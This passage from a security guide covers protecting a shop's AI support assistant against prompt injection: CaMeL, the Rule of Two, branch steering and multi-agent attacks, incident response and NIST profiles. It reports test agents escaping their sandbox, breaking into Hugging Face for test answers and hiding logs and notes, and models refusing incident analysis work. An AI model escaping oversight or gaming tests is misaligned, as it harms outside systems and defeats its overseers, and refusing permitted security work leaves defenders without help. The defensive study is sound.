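A firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations can stop an attacker's program from sending records to the attacker's server, downloading more malware or opening a reverse shell. The shop's code worker needs no internet connection because it only reads delivery records and returns a result.

An agent that browses the web needs a looser rule. For a travel assistant, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests allowing only web addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones the agent constructed itself. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide stolen data in an address, but the assistant can no longer open every page a traveller might ask about.

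The usual weakness is an allowed site that relays data, like the Microsoft Teams service in EchoLeak. Any site where strangers can open accounts has a similar problem. The credential-stealing program QUIETVAULT used GitHub this way, and many software companies have to allow GitHub. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that email is another such route. Where possible, the rule should name a particular account or recipient instead of a whole service.

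#### Approval of actions that cannot be undone

Some actions, such as sending money or deleting records, are difficult or impossible to reverse. Before approving one, a person should see what will change, where, and who will receive anything, because the name of a familiar tool is not enough to judge the action by.

Approval takes too much staff time if it covers too many actions. Suppose the assistant makes 400 order changes a day and a member of staff takes 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If only 20 of the changes need approval, checking takes 10 minutes.

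The larger number also makes it more likely that staff will approve by habit. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even cautious people slip, and mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that many commands mean nothing to a non-expert, and that an attacker can hide data in invisible characters. Meta also warns about blind confirmation. None of them measured how often people approve requests without checking them. The shop could measure this by occasionally sending its approvers a harmless request that they should refuse.

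Tallam and Miller propose three tiers to reduce the number of prompts. Reading open data needs only an automatic check, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if any input is untrusted, and irreversible or external actions need the strictest approval.

### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

The six measures limit what a tool call can do, while the designs below limit which text can cause one. These designs are built on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, even with filters and training that make this less likely.

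#### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment with no real mail, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration partway through. For example, it may browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens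 internal systems.

The rule is simple to apply, but it treats each property as either present or absent. A code worker has property B whether it can read one month of delivery records or the whole company's storage. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to narrow permissions. Starting a new session helps only if nothing harmful carries over, for example in the agent's long-term memory.

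#### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
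|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose a wrong action from the list, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
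| Dual LLM | One model plans and never reads outside text; a second model reads it and has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Change values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, before the removal |

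Planning in advance limits an agent more if it has to read something before it can know what to do next. An email assistant rarely does, so it loses little. A database agent loses more, because it can no longer use the results of one query to decide whether it needs another. An action selector refuses any reasonable request that its developers did not foresee.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual LLM pattern with code-then-execute. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

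1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program in a restricted form of Python.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as derived from the email, and therefore untrusted. These labels are called capabilities.
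5. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is not already a trusted one, it can ask the user.

Hidden text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the email. But the text can make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels and policy checks in steps 4 and 5 defend against this, which the original dual LLM pattern did not.

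The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users may tire of approval requests. This worries Willison, who still has not fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system after two decades in application security.

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with 35 attack goals. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%, but this figure is second-hand and they cite the wrong paper for CaMeL, so later tests are a better guide.

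#### When one agent instructs another

Many companies now use one agent to direct several others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole group.

They built a system of three agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the same details to an outside email address. The first agent read the database and the coordinating agent passed on the summary, and neither followed the instruction. But the third agent treats requests from the coordinator as trusted, and the summary arrived as part of one. Its planner therefore read the hidden instruction and added a step to email the attacker.

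Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. If one agent in a group has a tool that returns untrusted text, and agents can pass tool results to one another, then at least one user request will lead an agent to build its instruction to another agent from that text. The second agent's plan will then depend on the untrusted text. The proof doesn't show how often attackers can exploit this weakness.

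Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Values derived from that output have to go through the data channel, where the receiving planner cannot read them.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives the share that succeeded:

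| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against taking the GPT-5.5 row as evidence that better models make CaMeL unnecessary. GPT-5.5 may have resisted only the attacks in this benchmark, they argue, and adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every leading model they tried. Multi-CaMeL's zeros may also be specific to this benchmark, although its design gives a further reason to expect injected instructions to fail.

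#### The cost in completed tasks

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. More capable models seem to handle planning in advance better. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to handle results it has not seen.

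Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, is also an author of this study, so tests by other groups matter. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites its attacks over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each one worked. They found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks when there was no attack. Rewording an attack does little against CaMeL because its checks depend on where a value came from, not its wording.

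Two other defences, Progent and DRIFT, restrict the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. Progent reduced the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The rewritten attacks also raised the success rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to 6.4%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge instructions while the agent runs, and an attacker can try to manipulate that model. Some of the researchers helped develop DRIFT and a fourth defence, ROPE, so they had little reason to favour CaMeL, but they may have had a reason to stress its costs.

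*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a worse result for CaMeL. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that screens outside text before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL let through one attack and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance, but the gap in completed tasks is too large to be chance. However, filters have done much worse against attackers who adapt than against fixed cases.

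CaMeL is also slow. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than 10 seconds, based on response times for the older GPT-4. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because CaMeL writes whole programs.

#### Agents that operate a screen

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that clicks and types on a screen, because what will appear there can't be known beforehand. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

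An attacker cannot add a branch to the agent's plan but can trick the agent into taking a bad one, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can contain a fake cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. A policy cannot easily forbid this, since the same click may be harmless on one page and dangerous on another.

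*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 101 tasks. Branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against dual LLM agents, so separating the two models gave almost no protection. The paper's own system, COBRA, fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the agents' usefulness. The same team designed both the defence and the test, and Shumailov is also an author of this paper, so another group needs to confirm the result.

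#### Attacks that remain

An attacker who cannot choose the assistant's actions may still be able to make it give a customer false information, such as the wrong reason for a delay. CaMeL also treats the user's own message as trusted, so it offers no protection against a malicious customer, or against an honest one who pastes in an attacker's text. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may include an attacker's instruction, which the person reading it then follows. Some information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

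These designs also depend on the software around the model. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway or the interpreter does not need to manipulate a model, and only that component's permissions then limit the damage.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on how precisely the user states the task. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside text. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of the tasks where the user left the action itself open, such as "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at 11% or less for every kind. Progent and DRIFT did this partly by allowing only read-only tools when the action was open, so some of the safety may come from the agent not completing the task.

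### The support assistant with narrower permissions

The support assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation for a customer service chatbot, but they assume that the documents it looks up come from inside the company. The shop's assistant looks up tickets that customers wrote, so it also needs the map-reduce pattern. The shop could make these changes:

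| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Reads and changes every order | Reads the logged-in customer's orders and can change only the delivery date or address |
| Orchestration framework | Permanent tokens for four other parts | Tokens that last 15 minutes and cover one conversation |
| Ticket lookup | Puts old tickets into the main model's input | A model without tools reads each ticket and returns one of eight causes of delay |
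| Code worker | Cloud role reads all company storage | Cloud role reads one month of delivery records; no internet connection |
| Address changes | Take effect at once | Wait until the customer confirms the new address by email |

An attacker can still file a ticket telling the assistant to redirect orders, and the model that reads it may follow the instruction. But that model can only output one of the eight causes, so at worst a customer is told the cause was customs when it was bad weather. The shop's ordinary software should write the confirmation email and send it to the address already on the account, so that injected text cannot change what the customer sees.

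These measures help less with the gateway, which needs provider keys and has to read every prompt. The shop can set spending limits with the providers and keep the order tool off the gateway, but an intruder on the gateway would still see customers' conversations.

#### What the narrower cloud role saves

Of these changes, the code worker's narrower role saves the most money. The first row below comes from the earlier ranking. In the second, the attacker's program can read only a month of delivery records, and the loss falls to an assumed $100,000:

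| | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reads all storage | 30% × 50% = 15% | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Role reads one month of delivery records | 30% × 50% = 15% | $100,000 | $15,000 |

With the narrower role, the attacker's program gets into the worker and uses the role as often as before, but it can reach less. The earlier estimate of $30,000 for this repair assumed that fewer programs would do harm and that each would still cost the full $1,000,000. Assuming the same number of intrusions with a smaller loss from each fits the repair better, because changing the role puts the payroll and backups out of every program's reach.

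The shop's largest expected loss is now gateway takeover, at $40,000. The new ticket lookup should also reduce the 30% chance that injected text reaches the worker, although an attacker can still type instructions straight into the chat. The shop should repeat its injection tests before it claims a lower figure.

#### Requests the assistant can no longer serve

The assistant can still explain why an order is late, work out the carrier's average delay over the past month and move a delivery to another day. It can no longer do the following:

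| Customer's request | What prevents it | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Send my mother's order to my house." | The order belongs to another account | The mother has to log in |
| "I can't log in, but here is my order number." | There is no login session | Staff check who the customer is |
| "Do whatever this letter from the carrier says." | The letter would choose the action | The assistant asks which change the customer wants |
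| "Give me what you gave the last person with this problem." | The main model cannot read old tickets | Staff look up the case |
| "Look at this tracking page for me." | The assistant cannot open outside addresses | The customer has to describe the problem |
| "Change the address now, the van is leaving." | The change waits for confirmation | The parcel may go to the old address |
| "How late has this carrier been since last year?" | The code worker can read only one month | The assistant gives last month's figure |

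The shop can use its old tickets to estimate how common these requests are. If these requests make up 5% of 10,000 conversations a month and each takes staff six minutes, the extra work is 50 hours a month. Narrowing the cloud role adds almost none of that work, since it affects only the last request in the table, and it reduces expected loss by $135,000 a year.

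## Detecting an intrusion and recovering from it

Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do, but the intruder keeps those permissions until someone notices the intrusion and revokes them. The best-documented case at an AI company is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs the model repository described earlier. The main records are Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, and its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), dated 27 July.

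OpenAI later confirmed that the intruder was a group of its own AI agents under test. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### From a dataset to administrator access

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the timeline's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). These figures cover the whole campaign of about four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face, setting up a base on someone else's server and looking for a way in. They were inside for about two and a half days, from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Dubach, in *The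 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face had to correct its wording on this. The distinction between the whole campaign and the time inside Hugging Face determines which logs investigators need to search.

The intrusion went through four stages:

1. **The worker.** The agents used malicious datasets to exploit two flaws in a program that processes datasets. One flaw gave them the worker's local files, including secrets, and the other let them run code through a template, as described earlier.
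2. **The node.** On the evening of 11 July they created a container with access to the whole disk of the machine it ran on (a node), and so became the machine's administrator. They spread to eleven nodes.
3. **Credentials.** They took cloud and cluster credentials, including a signing key that let them issue valid login tokens of their own.
4. **Other clusters.** One stolen credential made them administrators of several internal clusters, because Hugging Face had given a shared account too many permissions by mistake.

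noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the privileged container to 19:53 UTC and the administrator access to 22:43. Less than three hours therefore separated control of one machine from control of several clusters. The agents took 7,677 recorded actions that day, an average of one every 11 seconds.

The agents also found a store of 136 keys. Tailscale (2026), whose software Hugging Face uses for its private network, reports that one was a reusable key for adding test machines. The agents copied it to servers outside the company and used it to add 181 machines to the network. The key worked as designed, and the agents did not exploit a flaw in Tailscale's software.

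### What the agents accessed

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which appear to contain answers to the test and to a related one. It found no access to other customer content. The agents also read an internal database and records of search queries. According to noze, the agents never wrote to that database, and network records show that they did not copy it in bulk.

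The attackers gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but the company's own review found no unauthorised changes. Its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes, and the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. According to noze, no outside investigator had confirmed these findings.

Early counts can change. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on the same day as the timeline but mentioned only three partial datasets, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Even the later figure of five covers only customer content, not the 136 keys or the clusters that the agents controlled.

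The agents also stored material in public repositories on Hugging Face itself, where anyone who found it could have copied it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring team retrieved 510 objects from two of these repositories, including stolen files with their contents largely intact.

The damage could have been much worse. AuthMind, a security company, notes that the credential store denied 84 operations and that the cloud role's policy blocked every attempt to make changes. These denials support the case for narrow permissions. But the agents also ran their destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result, and a criminal might not have done so.

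### Why the alerts did not bring an immediate response

Hugging Face detected the attack through alerts from the tools that monitor running programs and from the system that collects logs across the company. A language model separates real signals from daily noise in these alerts, and Hugging Face says that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. The company contained it before OpenAI made contact.

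Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* summarises a briefing in which the team told other security leaders that its systems had given the alerts too low a priority. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal did not reach one that quickly on that Saturday.

Accounts differ on whether the software connected the signals in time. According to noze, it did not correlate them during the attack. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that it did, but failed to escalate the attack. Delinea's version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure and Evron's notes. If it is right, more alerts would not have helped much, because the software already had the evidence and only needed to notify someone.

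Each signal's severity was also hard to judge. Most of the agents' actions failed, and each failed probe looked minor. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, writes in a SANS Institute article that individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation. Evron adds that legitimate use of an AI agent platform can resemble an attack.

The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team cut their network access. That was about 39 and a half hours after they became administrators of several clusters. The response was fast compared with Mandiant's median time to discovery of 14 days, but someone would have had to act within three hours on a Saturday night to stop the agents before they reached the other clusters.

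### What the case supports

Hugging Face's experience supports some parts of a response procedure better than others:

| Step | Supported by the case | From general guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Service, program and network records | Prompts and tool calls |
| Alert | Call a responder at any hour | Which events to choose; decoy credentials |
| Contain | Cut network access | How to pause a company's own agent |
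| Revoke | Replace affected credentials, then others as a precaution | The order |
| Analyse | Have a model ready that will accept attack material | Limits on that model's permissions |
| Rebuild | Rebuild any machine that remains in doubt | When to stop inspecting |
| Check what survives | Compare packages and images with known copies | Agent memory and instruction files |

The middle column has gaps because the agents attacked ordinary software, and nobody has reported that they manipulated a model belonging to Hugging Face. The case therefore offers little evidence about detecting prompt injection.

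### What to log

For the shop's support assistant, four kinds of record would answer most questions after an intrusion:

- **Prompts:** the full input to each model call, with the source of each passage, so that investigators can find the ticket that made the assistant act.
- **Tool calls:** each call and its result, with the customer whose request led to it.
- **Identities:** every login, new token and secret read, with the machine it came from.
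- **Machines and network traffic:** the programs that each machine starts and the addresses it connects to.

A shared identifier should link the four records, so that an engineer can trace a changed address in the order database back to a tool call, then to a conversation, and finally to a passage in an old ticket.

Components should be able to add to the logs but not change or delete them. The agents at Hugging Face turned off logging in the Tailscale program they ran. Tailscale points out that network records can come from both ends of a connection, so the machine an intruder connects to still records the connection. A company has to turn on these records before an intrusion.

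Prompt logs contain customers' messages, so they are themselves a data security risk. The shop could keep them for 90 days in a separate account that only two people can open. That period would cover most intrusions but not a typical case of espionage, which took victims a median of 122 days to discover in Mandiant's data.

### Which events should wake someone

Elastic, which sells detection software, advises companies to alert on outcomes that matter whichever program causes them, even if that program is an approved agent. It matched its rules to public descriptions of the Hugging Face attack and did not test them on the company's own records. Adapted to the shop, and with Tailscale's advice on new machines, its list might be:

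- the code worker or the sorting model's server opens a command shell or downloads a program;
- a component reads many secrets, or one it has never needed;
- a machine's credential appears at a new address, or creates another credential;
- a component connects to an unfamiliar outside address, especially after encoding data;
- an unknown machine joins the private network;
- an unexpected program changes an agent's settings.

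Some of these events have innocent causes, and alerting only when two occur close together reduces false alarms. Suppose unusual connections and unusual reads of secrets each cause one false alarm a day on the same machine. If the two are unrelated, they occur within ten minutes of each other about once every 72 days (1 × 1 × 20/1,440 = 0.014 times a day), which is rare enough for a team to wake someone each time. But a software update may cause both at once, so the engineers should test the rule on a month of old logs before relying on it.

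Decoy credentials produce even fewer false alarms. The shop could put a fake provider key in the gateway's configuration file and call the engineer on duty whenever anyone uses it, since no legitimate program would. Lee recommends using decoys widely because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real credentials. Attendees at Evron's briefing thought decoys would have helped Hugging Face, but nobody has tested this.

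The alert should reach someone with the authority to act. Lee's article recommends authorising shutdowns in advance, and the shop has already done this if it followed the earlier advice to name someone on each shift.

### Containing an agent

Responders should block all outgoing traffic from the affected machines except the connections they need for the investigation. Blocking the attacker's address would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents sent commands and results through ordinary public websites, including more than a hundred single-use addresses, and through Hugging Face's own platform. Stopping a single program would also have failed, because the agents' programs restarted themselves across the eleven nodes.

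If the shop's own assistant has started to act for an attacker, the person on duty should:

1. Stop it from accepting new conversations or starting new tool calls.
2. Cut its outgoing network access.
3. Cancel its tokens and any delivery changes that are still waiting for confirmation.
4. Save its memory, its current input and a snapshot of each machine.

Pausing the assistant is better than deleting it because its input may contain the only copy of the attacker's text. While the assistant is paused, the customer sees an apology and a phone number.

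Some responders prefer to watch an intruder to find every machine involved before acting. This is risky when the intruder moves from one machine to several clusters in three hours. Against an automated attacker, the organization should cut off every suspicious machine at once, even if some turn out to be clean.

### Which credentials to revoke first

Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked for some of its own credentials to be revoked, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

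The disclosure does not give the order in which the team worked. A sensible order is to start with credentials that can create other credentials. If the intruder has a signing key, cancelling individual tokens achieves nothing, because the intruder can issue more. The shop's order might be:

1. Administrators' logins to the cloud account, and any key that signs or issues tokens.
2. Credentials that can change code, orders or backups.
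3. Provider keys.
4. Credentials that can only read information.

An exception is any credential the intruder is currently using, which engineers should revoke first. They also need to remove whatever the intruder created with the old credentials. At Hugging Face, this meant removing both the 181 added machines and the key used to add them.

Responders should replace every credential the compromised machines could read, not just those the logs show the intruder taking. The agents had split and scrambled much of the data they sent out. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and investigators found the rest after they worked out how to unscramble the data.

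The engineers should create new credentials on a clean computer and install them only on rebuilt machines, because the intruder may still control the old ones and could steal the new credentials too. Evron lists the ability to replace every credential at once among the main lessons. The shop can rehearse the replacement once a year and time it, since on the first attempt the engineers will probably find a key that nobody knows how to change.

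### Analysing the attack with a model

Reading 17,600 actions at 30 seconds each would take one person about 147 hours. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from false trails. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face's first choice of models did not work for the analysis, which required sending them large amounts of real attack material. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the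 attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Evron concludes that a company cannot reliably defend itself without open-weight models. That is a lot to conclude from one incident, since a provider could give known responders wider access. But Lee warns that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. Hugging Face itself advises having such a model ready, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

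A small company may not own hardware that can run such a model. It could test one on a rented machine in a separate account, or ask its incident-response contractor which model the contractor uses and whether that model accepts attack material.

A model that analyses the logs may report an event that never took place, because the agents left thousands of lines of incoherent text and made-up output in them. An analyst should therefore check each important finding against the original record. The logs also contain the attacker's text, which could include a prompt injection, so the model should have no outside connection and no tools that can change anything.

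While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's team also recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside server the agents had used as a base. The reconstruction depends heavily on these logs, which most victims will not have. A company that has only its own logs should expect a less complete account and replace more credentials as a precaution.

### When to rebuild machines

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Lee. The agents had scattered code from their test across its machines, and the code closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team rebuilt any machine where it could not tell the two apart.

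Inspecting many machines is less reliable than it seems. If inspection finds a hidden program nine times out of ten, and ten machines each contain one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The shop should rebuild any machine on which the intruder gained administrator access, and any other machine with a file or program that nobody can explain after about an hour.

Before rebuilding, the engineers need to save a snapshot as evidence and fix the original flaw. Hugging Face closed both routes that ran through its dataset loader. If it had restored the old software without closing them, another malicious dataset could have let the agents back in. The backups used for rebuilding should date from before the earliest possible entry, which may be days before the first alert.

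Replacing the gateway may take an hour if the shop keeps scripts that build each machine. If an engineer set the gateway up by hand two years ago, replacing it could take a week, and the shop will be tempted to keep the old machine.

### Changes that survive a restart

A rebuilt machine can reload the intruder's changes from memory, settings or a model file. Replacing a model also does not remove the influence of text that the new model can still read. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in a shared package store. A newer model that began training on 11 June could read notes that earlier agents had left, according to Willison.

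General guidance is the main basis for the following checks:

- **Long-term memory:** restore a copy from before the intrusion, or delete every entry written since.
- **Instruction files and settings:** compare each one with the approved version, including files in home and Downloads folders, and remove any tool server that nobody approved.
- **Skills, plugins and packages:** delete them and install the recorded versions again.
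- **Retrieval documents:** review everything that anyone added or edited since the earliest possible entry.
- **Models and adapters:** compare each file's hash with the recorded one.

The retrieval store takes the longest. If the shop receives 300 tickets a day and the intruder may have been inside for five days, there are 1,500 new tickets to check, plus any older ones that the store's records show as edited. If the intruder could also alter those records, it is safer to restore the whole store from a backup and review the new tickets before adding them.

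A matching hash is useful only if the intruder could not also have changed the recorded hash. Like a signature, it does not show that the model is harmless. If the shop trained its sorting model during the intrusion, it should go back to the previous model and train a new one on examples it has checked. Testing the suspect model with ordinary messages could easily miss a change that affects only one kind of complaint.

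The assistant can then return in stages, at first answering questions without being able to change orders. For the next few months, the engineers should keep an alert on every revoked key. An attempt to use one will fail, but it shows that someone still has a copy, and the address it comes from may lead the engineers to a machine they missed.

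## Judging a system against standards and law

Customers, insurers, auditors and regulators may ask the shop to show that its assistant is secure, and the shop will want to ask the same of its gateway vendor and model providers. A regulator can compel an answer, and a large customer can require tests in its contract, but a small customer usually has to accept the report the supplier gives everyone. Published standards help small customers most, because a supplier can't easily call a question unreasonable when it comes from a standard.

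### The NIST Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to organising a security programme. Version 2.0 has six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which break down into 106 specific outcomes called subcategories. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through these outcomes and describe what changes when an organisation uses AI. They sort their advice into three focus areas:

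- Securing AI System Components ("Secure") covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on.
- Conducting AI-Enabled Cyber Defense ("Defend") covers the use of AI to protect an organisation.
- Thwarting AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks ("Thwart") covers attackers who use AI.

The support assistant falls under the Secure area. A supplier that claims to follow the profile should say which area it means, since a company that uses AI only to sort its security alerts could truthfully claim to follow Defend.

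Every outcome has a priority in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). These are some of the entries for Secure, with a check that the shop could make for each:

| CSF outcome | Priority | What the draft adds for AI | A check for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of network traffic (ID.AM-03) | 1 | Separate the traffic of people, ordinary programs, AI tools and outsiders | Does the code worker connect to anything except the delivery records? |
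| Inventory of data (ID.AM-07) | 1 | Record where training data came from and how it has changed | Who wrote the examples behind the sorting model? |
| Record of threats (ID.RA-03) | 1 | Consider that an attacker may manipulate a model into running code | Can a support ticket reach the code worker? |
| Identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) | 1 | Give AI systems their own traceable identities | Do the framework, tool server and code worker have separate logins? |
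| Inventory of software (ID.AM-02) | 2 | Expect AI features inside purchased products to be hard to spot | Which purchased products contain a model? |

For many outcomes, such as the hardware inventory, the draft adds no AI-specific guidance and notes that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". It assumes the organisation already has a security programme, so a company without one should start with the framework itself.

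Megas and colleagues acknowledge that their priorities are subjective and that an organisation may need different ones. The shop should probably raise the software inventory to priority 1, because it can't patch a gateway it has forgotten. The draft also recommends listing models, keys and agents with their permissions, but it gives this advice under Defend, for AI tools used in defence. Such a list would be at least as useful for the support assistant.

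#### Where the profile stands

The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence. Older documents keep the old term, so anyone looking for NIST's guidance has to search for both terms.

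The final version may be some way off, because the roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) puts an initial public draft, another workshop and possibly a second public draft before it. The priorities could also change. In April NIST presented four options for them, including dropping them. Another option would rate each outcome by how far it differs from ordinary cybersecurity instead of by how urgent it is. On NIST's sample slide for that option, the Secure rating for identities and credentials went from 1 to "Minimal". A supplier that claims to meet every high priority should therefore name the draft it used.

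Participants in the January workshop raised concerns about the stability of the Cyber AI Profile and asked for consistent terms and worked examples (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

The profile is voluntary, but it could still matter in court because regulators and plaintiffs may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. The shop can prepare by writing down its reasons whenever it chooses a different priority from the draft's.

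### NIST's control overlays

The profile describes outcomes, and NIST's SP 800-53 catalogues controls that can achieve them. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays: one each for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

At the start of December 2026, the project offered only an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, from January. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, so it is about a year behind. The volumes that apply to the support assistant are those on generative and agentic systems, which NIST scheduled for before early 2027.

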